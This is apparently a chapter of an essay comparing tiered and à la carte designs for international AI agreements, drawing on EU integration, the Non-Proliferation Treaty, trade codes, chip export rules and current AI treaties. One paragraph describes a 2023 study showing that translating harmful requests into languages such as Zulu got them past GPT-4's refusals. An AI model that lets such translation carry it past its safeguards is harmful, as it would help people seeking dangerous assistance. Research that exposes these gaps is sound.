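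A European core consists of the states that want the most shared rules, but the states most able to build AI may not be the ones that want to regulate it together. If a leading developer state resembles C, a core of willing states would leave out some of the most important systems, and a core chosen by ability could adopt only the rules that state accepts. AI capability also spreads, because anyone with enough computing power can run a model once a company publishes its weights, the numbers it learns in training. A list of core states drawn up this year could therefore be out of date long before the treaty is.

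Supporters also argue that the states with the heaviest duties should decide what those duties are. If B and C could vote on how A's laboratories test their models, they could impose burdens that they would not share. This is a good reason to keep outsiders from outvoting the core on its own obligations, but a weaker reason to give them no say at all, because A's decisions also affect people in B and C. Some political theorists therefore describe such exclusion as domination.

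Whether outer states gain from the core's work, as is usually argued, depends on the commitment. Suppose that most people in B and C use models from A. If A's developers train those models to refuse help with mass-casualty weapons, people everywhere are safer, including those in states that signed nothing. Even then, B may gain less than it expects, because a safeguard that works in A's languages may fail in B's. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) found that harmful requests OpenAI's GPT-4 refused in English often succeeded after translation into languages such as Zulu. Developers have had time to work on the problem since, but B would have no vote with which to insist on a test in its own language.

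B wants the same political even-handedness as A but needs a different test for it, since A's developers may not know which words are partisan in B. C doesn't want the result of commitment 5, on religion, family and sexuality, so the better A's developers carry it out, the more C has to object to. C could ban the models, which would deprive its people of useful tools, or ask a developer for a special version and depend on that company's goodwill. A right to comment on drafts would help B much more than C, because B's problem is mostly that A lacks information.

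### The hard core of 1994

The best-known European plan for a core is the paper that Wolfgang Schäuble and Karl Lamers published on 1 September 1994. Schäuble led the Christian Democrats in the German parliament, and Lamers was their foreign policy spokesman. The EU was about to grow from twelve members to fifteen, with central and eastern European countries likely to follow, and Schäuble and Lamers feared it would become a loose group of states with little in common beyond trade. They wanted Germany, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg to integrate further in monetary, budgetary, economic and social policy, without other members being able to veto this.

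Schäuble and Lamers wrote that any member willing and able to meet the requirements could enter the core, and they named Italy, Spain and Britain as countries they hoped to involve more closely. This did not reassure those countries. Italy, a founding member, resented its place outside. Six days after the paper was published, the British prime minister, John Major, said in a lecture in Leiden that he recoiled from a union in which some members were "more equal than others". He wanted Britain to be free to stay out of policies without ranking lower for doing so.

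The plan never became an institution. Its closest equivalent was the euro, which began in 1999 with eleven members, including Italy and Spain. Italy had introduced a "tax for Europe" to reduce its deficit in time. The entry criteria were already in the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, so the paper probably had little influence on this. But Italy knew exactly which numbers it had to reach, and it reached enough of them to persuade the other governments. If an AI core admitted states on a general judgement of trustworthiness, B would have no such targets.

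### The European Economic Area

The European Economic Area (EEA) shows how an outer circle works over decades. It extends the EU's single market to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which apply the EU's rules on goods, services, capital and workers but have no vote on them. The three countries also contribute money to poorer EU members. They stay out of the common policies on farming, fishing and external trade.

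The core deliberately withheld a vote from the outer circle. In January 1989 Jacques Delors, the president of the European Commission, offered the EU's western European neighbours a partnership with common decision-making institutions. A year later he told them that joint decisions would require membership. Seven countries negotiated the EEA agreement anyway, though Swiss voters then rejected it. EU membership was open to the seven, and three of them, Austria, Finland and Sweden, chose to join in 1995, a year after the EEA came into operation.

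The countries that remained have some influence before a law exists, because their experts sit on committees that help the Commission draft proposals. After the EU adopts a law, a joint committee adds it to the EEA agreement. Norway can refuse at that point, but the EU may respond by suspending the related part of the agreement. In 2011 the Norwegian government announced that it would reject a directive on postal services. The next government dropped the objection two years later.

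An official Norwegian review, *Outside and Inside* (2012), led by the law professor Fredrik Sejersted, estimated that Norway had adopted about three-quarters of the EU's law. The committee called the arrangement a serious democratic problem. Yet Norwegians have voted against EU membership twice, and successive governments have kept the country in the EEA. An outer circle can evidently last if the benefit is large and the core can withhold it from states that leave.

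The AI Act is officially a "text with EEA relevance", so the EU expects the three countries to adopt it without a vote on it. But Norway's values are close to those of most EU members, and much of what it adopts concerns products and companies. C would be in the same legal position but would disagree about something much more basic. A regime of AI values would also need to offer something as attractive as the single market, such as access to A's models or customers.

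The EU is now planning another outer circle, for countries that hope to join. Under a Commission plan of October 2026, candidates could take part in selected policies before membership if they were ready to enforce the rules and followed the EU's foreign policy, including its sanctions. EUalive's *Commission sets out how the EU would absorb new members* (2026) adds that the EU could withdraw this access. In April the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had suggested that Ukraine take part in the work of the EU's institutions without voting rights, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). These candidates do have a route to full membership, though the Commission proposed no accession dates.

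### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970, has a closed core. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify. States that tested later cannot enter the core, so India, which first tested in 1974, could join the treaty only by giving up its weapons. India has stayed out and calls the treaty discriminatory.

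The other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections of their nuclear material. In return they get help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise in Article VI that all parties will negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. This is an unusual promise of convergence, because the core is supposed to give up the weapons that set it apart, rather than the outer states moving into the core.

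The treaty is multi-tier by the end-point test, with a weak multi-speed element. Article VI is legally binding, and in 1996 the International Court of Justice held unanimously that it requires states to bring the negotiations to a conclusion. But the article sets no deadline or intermediate steps. World stockpiles fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 in 2025, mainly because Washington and Moscow had their own reasons to cut them. China's arsenal has grown. Review conferences in 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document, and in 2017 impatient non-nuclear states adopted a separate treaty banning the weapons, which none of the five has joined.

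Schäuble and Lamers wanted a European core that did more than the other member states, but in the Non-Proliferation Treaty the core has the lightest restrictions. The core also controls amendments, which need the consent of all five of its members. If those with the heaviest duties should decide, the outer states should therefore have more votes.

One important success of the treaty is that nuclear weapons have spread less than President Kennedy feared. In 1963 he thought 15 to 25 states might have them in the 1970s, but only nine do today. Historians disagree about how much the treaty contributed, since American security guarantees also gave allies such as Germany and Japan less reason to build a bomb.

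An AI treaty would resemble this one if it let states with advanced laboratories keep them and barred all other states from building similar ones. Its drafters would struggle to find an equivalent of the 1967 date, because no single event marks when a state acquires advanced AI. B might accept such a treaty in exchange for reliable access to the core's models. Given what happened to Article VI, B would have good reason to ask for specific amounts of access by specific dates.

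### Two-speed Europe in 2026

On 27 January 2026 the German finance minister, Lars Klingbeil, called for a two-speed Europe. The next day he and his colleagues from France, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain agreed in a video call to work on capital markets, the international role of the euro, defence investment and critical minerals. The group became known as the E6. In *Tomorrow, a Europe of Six?* (2026), Duval notes that the six have 70 per cent of the EU's population and 72 per cent of its economic output but make up 22 per cent of its members.

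Klingbeil said that others could join, but Chronicle.lu's *6 European economies vow to drive progress on stalled projects* (2026) noted that it was unclear at what stage. Simon Harris, Ireland's finance minister, objected to a club whose members qualified by size. According to Spotmedia's *A country openly defies the EU's economic heavyweights*, he would have preferred groups of countries that share a view on a given issue, which is in effect an à la carte model rather than a tiered one.

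In February Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the Commission, recommended a different instrument, enhanced cooperation. It lets at least nine members use the EU's institutions to adopt rules that bind only themselves, after the whole EU has failed to agree within a reasonable time. Other members may attend the debates but not vote, and they can join later. EU leaders had used it in December 2025 to arrange a €90 billion loan to Ukraine without Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic. The E6 has too few members to use it alone.

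At a leaders' retreat on 12 February, von der Leyen named two possible uses, a capital markets reform and a common legal form for companies. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, gave the 27 member states until June to make progress. The Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, said she would have opposed a two-speed Europe five or ten years earlier but now supported it. Liboreiro reports in *Leaders embrace two-speed Europe to break impasse as Macron sets June deadline* that António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, promised to avoid a two-speed Europe as far as possible. The next day, according to Liboreiro's *António Costa dials back two-speed Europe debate, says it's a 'non-issue'*, Costa called enhanced cooperation a "non-issue" and said some leaders were using the threat of an inner group to press one founding member, apparently Luxembourg, to accept European supervision of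 financial markets.

Negotiations on capital markets then mostly returned to all 27 members. In late May the E6 agreed a common position under which the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) in Paris would gradually take over supervision of the most important market infrastructure. According to RTÉ's *EU's big six agree common position on joint capital markets supervision*, German trading venues would have escaped mandatory European supervision at their current size. The other 21 members still had to agree. No breakaway group formed in June, and in July the finance ministers of all 27 set a new target of October. Luxembourg's minister, Gilles Roth, was still complaining about centralisation, as Bonini (2026) reports in *Financial markets*.

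On 9 October the ministers agreed on the Council's negotiating position, under which ESMA would supervise only the most significant cross-border trading venues and clearing bodies. Talks with the European Parliament come next, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment* (2026). Roth now spoke of a "win-win compromise", according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on European Financial Market Integration at Ecofin* (2026). The large states had not needed to go ahead without Luxembourg, but they had to settle for less centralisation than the Commission had proposed.

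In family law, by contrast, justice ministers formally recorded on 4 December that they could not agree unanimously on rules the Commission had proposed in 2022, under which parenthood established in one member state would count in all the others. The Brussels Times' *EU nations divided on parenthood rules as 9 states signal own pact* (2026) explains that nine or more states can now ask to proceed by enhanced cooperation, and that the rest may join at any time. This is the nearest European parallel to commitment 5. Two cases are too few for a general rule, but here the members could compromise on financial supervision and not on who counts as a child's parent.

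The three tests give different answers for the different things that leaders called "two-speed".

| Arrangement | Binding common end point | Same states outside each time | Common core | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E6 | No | Yes, the other 21 on all four topics | Existing EU law | Two-tier in form, but it has no power to adopt rules |
| Capital markets deal of October | Yes, the same rules for all | Nobody is outside | Existing EU law | No differentiation |
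| Enhanced cooperation | No | No | Existing EU law | Closest to à la carte |

The last row needs some explanation. Spain takes part in the enhanced cooperation on divorce law but not in the one on a unitary patent, and Sweden does the opposite, so neither country's list of commitments contains the other's. Members have no duty to converge either, and the EU treaty does not require candidate countries to accept rules made this way when they join. Enhanced cooperation is still rarely used, so these cases do not overturn the finding that the EU as a whole has no multi-menu pattern.

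So none of the new arrangements of 2026 was multi-speed, despite the name. The E6 could still become a true core if its six members signed their own treaties, but Duval warns that such a separate framework might accelerate the EU's crisis. In July, *Europe from Scratch* (2026), a report edited by Richard Youngs, described the results of leaders' many calls for reform as modest, and little changed that autumn.

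### Three groups of countries for AI chips

The United States, acting alone, made the clearest attempt to sort countries into tiers for AI. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which placed every country in one of three groups. The rule governed exports of advanced AI chips and of the weights of the most powerful closed models.

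| Group | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates | About 50,000 chips per country from 2025 to 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies |
| 3 | About two dozen countries, including China, Russia and Iran | Almost none |

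Group 3 largely followed an existing list of countries under US arms embargoes. For group 1, officials looked for governments with safeguards against the resale of chips to adversaries, and for economies where the use of advanced AI would serve shared security interests. A country in group 2 could double its limit by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and technology security. But the rule set no criteria for moving into group 1, so a country could join the core only if the United States chose to rewrite the list.

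The rule put only ten EU members in group 1, although goods move freely within the EU. The Commission quickly objected that the EU should be able to buy American chips without limits, and Poland's government also protested. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, called the rule misguided. Two days before the compliance deadline of 15 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Wallace and Wallace had described the same sensitivity to the word "tier" thirty years earlier.

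The other countries had accepted nothing, so this was not a regime in the sense used here. Group 2 was an exclusion, which was possible only because suppliers can refuse to ship chips. Nobody can withhold the safety that comes from a model's refusal to help with weapons. A future regime could connect the two by giving chips to states that accept commitment 2. The rule already set a similar condition for companies, which had to meet security standards to win approval for large data centres in group 2.

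The administration replaced the groups with separate deals. In May 2025 it reached a preliminary agreement that would reportedly let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, ten times what the old rule allowed a group 2 country over three years. In November it allowed state-backed companies in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each. In January 2026 it began to consider, case by case, licences to sell the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip, to China, a group 3 country. The Emirates had money and energy to offer and did far better than under the old limit. A country like B, with little to offer, might have been better off with the 50,000 chips the old rule allowed it.

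## À la carte: choosing commitments one by one

An à la carte regime sets no entry dates and does not rank its participants. C could help write the rules on shutting down AI systems and opt out of the norms on religion and family without being placed in an outer circle.

### Dahrendorf's lecture

Ralf Dahrendorf, a former European commissioner, judged in his Florence lecture *A Third Europe?* (1979) that the European Community had succeeded politically but failed as a set of institutions. In an extract on the blog of the British think tank Open Europe (2013), he wondered why officials thought à la carte was the worst thing that could happen, and blamed a "strange puritanism" according to which "Europe has to hurt in order to be good".

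Dahrendorf wanted common policies wherever states had common interests, and no pressure on states that were "not interested" or that "cannot, at a given point of time, join". C fits the first description and B the second, but he saw no need to treat the two groups differently.

Dahrendorf's lecture was more moderate than its reputation suggests. Brunazzo (2019), in *The Evolution of EU Differentiated Integration between Crises and Dilemmas*, quotes a passage in which he keeps "a short list of common and genuinely political decisions" for everyone. He also expected that voluntary action would usually lead to common policies. His example was the European Monetary System, a scheme to steady exchange rates that had begun that March. Any member could choose whether to take part, and he thought the scheme's success was already attracting the states outside. Britain joined its exchange rate mechanism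 in 1990, but the currency markets forced it out two years later.

The pure form, with a separate club for each policy, goes further than Dahrendorf did, although Holzinger and Schimmelfennig attribute it to him. In their account, the clubs are outside the EU treaties and governments negotiate the rules. In the running example, this would mean five AI agreements, each with its own members, votes and budget, and B and C might never meet.

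In *The traditional one-size-fits-all approach to European integration is obsolete*, Majone (2013) prefers this model to a two-speed Europe because the two-speed model assumes that the slower states will catch up. He points out that the gap between northern and southern Italy is still wide after 150 years of political and economic union, and expects the gap between northern Europe and future members from the Balkans to be wider than the one between Germany and Greece. He would turn the EU into a "club of clubs", with the European Commission mainly refereeing competition between states.

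But a club of clubs has trouble setting up common institutions. In *One size does not fit all*, Demertzis, Pisani-Ferry and colleagues (2018) ask who would choose the judges and elect the parliament if some members belonged only to a euro club and others only to an asylum club. They propose a more restrained form, in which every member would accept a "bare-bones" EU made up of the single market, trade policy, the common institutions, the rule of law and basic values. States could also choose among clubs for the euro, for borders and asylum, and for foreign policy. A state that joined a club would have to accept all its rules and would find it hard to leave, since otherwise each change of government could change the membership.

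An AI regime would need a common base for similar reasons. Somebody has to pay the inspectors and decide what happens when two agreements conflict. Without a common base, a developer could also face five separate inspections of the same model.

### Would B and C choose enough?

The argument for à la carte is that states can cooperate where they agree and leave each other alone where they do not. For this to work, three things have to be true:

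1. The commitments can be separated.
2. Each commitment works with only some states in it.
3. Costly but important commitments still find enough takers.

Suppose that B and C could sign any of the five commitments, or none.

| Commitment | Would B skip it? | Would C skip it? | Does it work with only some states in it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correction and shutdown | Only if B must inspect developers itself | Perhaps, if its rivals do | Only if the states with the most advanced developers join |
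| 2. No help with mass-casualty weapons | Yes, until somebody can test models for it | Perhaps, if its rivals do | Badly, if an outsider has a capable model that people abroad can use |
| 3. Disclosure | No | Perhaps, as its own business | Yes |
| 4. Political even-handedness | Only the tests | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Religion, family, sexuality | Only the tests | Yes | Yes |

The first premise is weaker than the numbered list makes it look. If a developer finds that its model gives advice on nerve agents, it has to be able to correct the model or withdraw it, so commitment 2 depends partly on commitment 1. Commitments 4 and 5 overlap too. When a user asks about a referendum on same-sex marriage, the rule on political even-handedness would require the model to treat both campaigns fairly, while an agreed norm on marriage might favour one of them. The negotiators would have to decide which rule prevails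 before any state could safely sign only one. (Whether developers can train a model to follow one standard without disturbing another is a further, technical question.)

According to Demertzis and colleagues, the EU treated its body of law as indivisible, so nobody wrote down which of its 35 chapters depend on one another. They think that a common trade policy can coexist with separate asylum policies, but that the single market needs common rules on competition and consumer protection. They want a list of such dependencies before anyone gets to choose. Drafting one for five AI commitments would be much less work, though the drafters would probably disagree about the overlap between commitments 4 and 5.

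The second premise holds best for disclosure and worst for commitment 2, because people abroad can use an untested model. This is also why a delay is more dangerous for commitment 2. How much C's absence matters depends on what its developers can build, and C has good engineers.

Those engineers also make the third premise doubtful. C doesn't object to commitment 2, but if A signs, C gets much of the safety without signing, and its own developers avoid the cost of the tests. A can reason the same way about C. Dahrendorf's rule of common policies for common interests doesn't help, because all the states share the interest and each would prefer the others to pay. Negotiators who offer the commitments separately also can't trade a signature on one for a concession on another.

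Majone answers that a club works when it can withhold a benefit from those who do not contribute. The shared library of secret pathogen tests could therefore attract B to commitment 2, but it would appeal less to C because C can write its own tests.

### The European Social Charter

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, has used the restrained form since the 1960s. Its European Social Charter covers rights such as fair pay, health care and housing. States can choose which parts bind them, within limits that the Council of Europe's *Accepted provisions of the European Social Charter* sets out. A state that ratifies the version revised in 1996 must do three things:

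- treat Part I, a list of general aims, as goals of its policy
- accept at least six of nine core articles, which cover the right to work (Article 1), the right to organise (5), collective bargaining (6), the protection of children (7), social security (12), social and medical assistance (13), the family (16), migrant workers (19) and equal treatment of men and women at work (20)
- accept at least 16 articles or 63 numbered paragraphs in total, out of 31 articles and 98 paragraphs.

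The original Charter of 1961 had a lower threshold. It required five of seven core articles, and ten articles or 45 paragraphs in total.

This rule sets a minimum for each state but doesn't guarantee that all of them share a core article. Any two states that each accept six of the Charter's nine core articles must share at least three (6 + 6 − 9 = 3), but if three states each left out a different three, no core article would bind all three states. Similarly, if the drafters of an AI regime required any three of the five commitments, including at least one of the two safety rules, C could sign 1, 3 and 5 and avoid the rule on weapons. To make commitment 2 universal, the drafters would have to require it specifically.

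The European Committee of Social Rights' *Activity Report 2025* (2026) records how many paragraphs each state accepted. France, Portugal and Spain accepted all 98. Azerbaijan accepted 47, which is allowed only because a state can qualify by counting articles instead of paragraphs. Of the 36 current parties to the revised Charter, ten accepted 90 or more when they ratified, and thirteen accepted 67 or fewer. Cyprus, Georgia, Moldova and North Macedonia each accepted exactly 63, the minimum number of paragraphs, and seem to have treated it as a target.

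Low capacity explains only some of the short lists. Iceland, one of the richest countries in Europe, accepted 58 paragraphs, while Serbia accepted 88. When Andorra signed, it declared that some articles caused difficulties because of "the particular structure of the Andorran society and economy", according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *European Social Charter (revised)*. That wording covers both inability and preference, and an outsider would struggle to say how much each contributed.

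The number of paragraphs a state accepts can also mislead. Türkiye accepted 91 of the 98 in 2007, more than Sweden or Finland had, but the seven it left out included all of Articles 5 and 6, on the right to organise and collective bargaining. Those omissions would suit a government that wanted to keep trade unions weak. Some states make even finer choices. The Council of Europe's *Acceptance of provisions of the Revised European Social Charter (1996)* notes that Serbia excluded its professional soldiers from one right under Article 6, and that Ireland, Malta and others accepted only some sub-paragraphs of certain provisions.

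Most changes since ratification have been additions. Bulgaria went from 61 paragraphs to 69, and Cyprus from 63 to 72. Latvia accepted only 25 under the old Charter but 90 when it moved to the new one in 2013. The organisation can ask governments to report on the provisions they have not accepted. *The Reykjavík Declaration*, an article on the Charter's role, describes the aim as acceptance of most provisions rather than "à la carte stagnancy". Glas (2026), in *The Chişinău Declaration on the European Social Charter*, reports that Malta accepted six more provisions and Norway two around the time of a conference in March 2026, and that four other states announced plans to add some.

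States have occasionally dropped a paragraph as well. The Czech Republic in 2008 and Poland in 2011 gave up a provision of the 1961 Charter that restricted night work by women and banned them from mines. By then the provision looked like discrimination. If they could only have accepted or rejected the entire treaty, they would have had to keep the outdated rule or leave. AI rules will age faster than rules on mining, so being able to drop a single provision is an advantage of the à la carte model.

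Progress is slow, though. Sixty-five years after the first Charter, six Council of Europe members apply only the old version, and Liechtenstein, Monaco, San Marino and Switzerland have ratified neither. The declaration adopted at the March conference merely encourages states to "consider" ratifying the revised text. Governments also do not always respect the provisions they picked. In 2025 the committee that monitors the Charter reached 213 conclusions on national law and practice and found a breach in 186. That share overstates how often governments breach the Charter, because under recent reforms the committee asks mainly about areas of concern.

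The Charter is good evidence that a menu with a minimum can last. But social rights meet the second premise unusually well, since a worker in Georgia benefits from Georgian labour law whatever Azerbaijan decides. The Charter is therefore a much better guide to commitments on disclosure and even-handedness than to commitments on weapons.

### The Tokyo Round codes and the single package

World trade offers a harder test, because one country's rules affect other countries' exporters. In the Tokyo Round, from 1973 to 1979, the members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) cut tariffs and wrote nine agreements on matters such as product standards, subsidies, customs valuation and government purchasing. Amending the main treaty required the votes of two-thirds of the members, which the rich countries could not count on, so they made the agreements optional. These agreements became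 known as codes.

Few developing countries signed the codes. By the early 1990s GATT had more than 100 members. About 45 had joined the code on product standards, the most popular, and about 25 had joined each of the codes on subsidies and anti-dumping duties. The government procurement code had only 12 parties, counting the European Community as one. Hong Kong, Israel and Singapore were the only parties to it from outside the rich industrial countries.

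The United States, the European Community and a few others had written most of the codes, and many developing countries saw little in them for their own exporters. The codes also required customs and standards offices that poorer governments lacked. Countries also often lost nothing by staying out. GATT members decided in November 1979 that the codes would not affect existing rights, including each member's right to be treated as well as any other. If a signatory began to value imports more fairly, non-signatories could benefit too.

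The subsidies code was different because the United States attached a benefit that it could withhold. Before imposing duties on subsidised imports from a signatory, it would check whether those imports were harming an American industry. Brazil, India and South Korea were among the developing countries that joined. When the United States refused to apply the code to India without further promises on export subsidies, India brought a complaint, and the two governments settled in 1981.

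In the next negotiation, the Uruguay Round of 1986–94, the major trading powers stopped letting countries choose which codes to sign. They wanted to prevent countries from benefiting from the codes without accepting their duties. Each code also had its own committee and dispute procedure, so governments argued about which code a case belonged under. Rich exporters also wanted rules on intellectual property that most developing countries would not have signed as a separate code. In return, they could offer better access to their markets for farm products and textiles.

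States that joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), founded in 1995, had to accept nearly all its agreements as a single package. The United States and the European Community then withdrew from the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), so a country that declined the package would have lost its guaranteed access to the world's two largest markets. Nearly all of GATT's 128 members had joined the WTO by 1997. Four agreements stayed optional, including the one on government procurement, which now has more than 20 parties.

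The package solved the participation problem, but many governments had accepted rules they could not apply. The World Bank economists Michael Finger and Philip Schuler estimated in 2000 that carrying out just three of the agreements might cost a country $150 million, more than the yearly development budget of many of the poorest members. The WTO had given developing countries extra time, so its package was also partly multi-speed. The least developed countries originally had until 2006 to apply most of the intellectual property rules, and after several extensions they now have until 2034.

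The Tokyo Round supports the worry about the third premise, because countries that could benefit from a rule without signing it mostly did not sign. A package would get C's signature on commitment 2 only if A and its partners could withhold something that C needed as much as developing countries needed export markets. A and its partners could then use the same pressure to make C accept commitment 5, much as rich exporters added intellectual property to a trade deal.

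### The EU's code of practice, chapter by chapter

Companies in the EU, too, have recently been able to choose among commitments. The AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots. To help providers meet these duties, independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code's chapters on transparency and copyright concern all such providers. The third chapter, on safety and security, concerns only the few whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

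In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the entire code. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but no large Chinese developer. The list had shrunk since the first day, when Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Outlook Business (2025) reports that it considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful. Meta signed nothing, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

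| Provider | Transparency | Copyright | Safety and security | How it shows compliance with the Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 full signatories | Signed | Signed | Signed | By following the code |
| xAI | Not signed | Not signed | Signed | By the code for safety, by other adequate means for the rest |
| Meta | Not signed | Not signed | Not signed | By other adequate means throughout |

The duties in the Act bind all of these companies equally, but each company chooses how to prove that it meets them. The European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Signatories also sit on a task force, chaired by the Commission's AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code. Bertuzzi (2025) adds in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Act requires the Commission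 to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, which can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These differences began to matter more on 2 August 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties had already applied for a year, but the Commission could demand information, access models or order a recall only from that date. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

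The code satisfies the first premise by design. Separate groups wrote the chapters, and each chapter corresponds to different duties in the Act, so xAI could accept one without leaving a gap in the others. The code is less encouraging on the third premise. xAI accepted the most demanding chapter and refused the two lighter ones, but refusing the safety chapter would not have freed it from the safety duties. A state that declines a commitment in an à la carte regime escapes the duty itself, so it has a much stronger reason to decline the demanding ones.

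The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a provider without any systemic-risk model may still sign the safety chapter if it names the models it will apply the chapter to. For smaller companies, this option creates more work than it saves. For everyone else, the code is partly a stopgap, because following it does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act. Once the EU adopts formal technical standards for general-purpose models, companies that follow them will be legally presumed to comply.

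## Which model existing AI agreements follow

Governments have promised one another far less about AI than the EU demands of companies. There are two treaties, one from the Council of Europe and one led by China, and neither is fully working yet. Most of the other agreements are declarations with no legal force, issued by leaders or ministers at summits.

### Two treaties and three declarations

The Council of Europe opened its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024, and describes it as the first legally binding international treaty in the field. Its parties must assess the risks of AI systems, give people a way to complain about decisions that rely on these systems, and notify people when they are dealing with a machine. The last duty is close to commitment 3 in the running example. A conference of government representatives will review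 how well the parties comply.

In late October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatories to the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights: the EU and 20 states, including the United States, Britain and Japan. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, and the EU is not a member. Three months must then pass, so the convention cannot enter into force before February 2027.

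China's alternative is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). The agreement describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes international cooperation on AI. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that WAICO operates outside the UN system. Its founding members include Brazil, Kenya, Russia, Indonesia and South Africa, according to a list published by the Indonesian news agency ANTARA (2026).

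Eight more countries signed at the end of July, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November WAICO had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify, according to Cao and Sun (2026) in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua. A foreign ministry spokesman said that China would keep working to get the organisation running and focus on practical cooperation and training for poorer countries. It is much less clear what members have to do about the behaviour of their AI systems.

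The summit declarations have had more signatories. About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI in Paris in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. The American vice-president, JD Vance, had warned the summit against excessive regulation. The British government thought the statement was vague on global governance and neglected national security. Both countries endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration in February 2026, along with China and more than 80 others. That declaration stresses voluntary cooperation, which probably made it easier for the United States to accept.

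Military AI has a separate series of summits. At the third, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed principles that included human responsibility for weapons that use AI. The United States and China did not endorse them. Both had endorsed the first declaration, at The Hague in 2023, and the United States had also endorsed the second, in Seoul in 2024.

### Who joined what

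| State | Council of Europe convention (not in force) | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 | Military AI, A Coruña 2026 | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed, not ratified | No | Yes | No | No |
| China | No | Yes | Yes | No | Signed and ratified |
| United Kingdom | Signed, not ratified | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| France | Covered by the EU's ratification | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| India | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
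| Japan | Signed, not ratified | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Brazil | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Signed |
| Kenya | No | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Signed |

France itself has not signed the convention, but the EU declared that the convention applies wherever the EU treaties do, within the limits of the EU's powers.

The unclear entries do not affect the main result. Without the military column and Kenya, the states' lists are:

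- United States and United Kingdom: {convention, New Delhi}
- France and Japan: {convention, Paris, New Delhi}
- India: {Paris, New Delhi}
- China and Brazil: {Paris, New Delhi, WAICO}

Some of these lists are nested. France and Japan accept everything that the United States and Britain accept, and China and Brazil accept everything that India accepts. But Japan has signed the convention and not joined WAICO, while China has done the reverse, so neither list contains the other. The same is true of the American and Indian lists. No state is outside every agreement, and the military declaration divides the groups further by separating Britain from the United States.

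None of the five texts obliges states to reach a common end point. The convention applies the same principles to every party from the start and does not oblige anyone to join. The agreements are therefore not multi-speed. They are closer to à la carte than to multi-tier because their lists of participating states overlap without one containing another.

That result calls for some caution because the table treats very different acts as equal. Endorsing a summit declaration takes little more than a minister's approval, and the three declarations cannot bind a state, so strictly speaking they contain no commitments. Signing a treaty is a bigger step, but a signatory that has not ratified has only a weak duty not to undermine the treaty's purpose. The New Delhi declaration looks like a common core because the United States, China and at least five of the other six states endorsed it, but nobody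 could enforce it.

Not every state outside the convention chose to stay out. The convention is open for signature only to members of the Council of Europe, the EU and the other states that helped to negotiate it. China, India, Brazil and Kenya did not take part in the negotiations, so they can join only by invitation once the convention is in force, and every party must agree to invite them. They might well have refused to sign, but they did not have the option. They are exempt from the convention's obligations but also excluded from joining freely, whereas the à la carte model assumes that states choose for themselves.

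If only the two treaties count, the pattern looks more like rival groups. The convention's 20 state signatories and the 27 members of the EU make 47 countries. Of the 37 countries that the Chinese foreign ministry and ANTARA name as members of WAICO, only Georgia is among those 47. If countries joined the two groups independently, about nine of the UN's 193 members would be in both (47 × 37 ÷ 193 ≈ 9). The small overlap is partly due to geography, since most of the 47 are European and most of the 37 are Asian or African. Even so, two treaties with only one member in common hardly form the single regime that all three models require.

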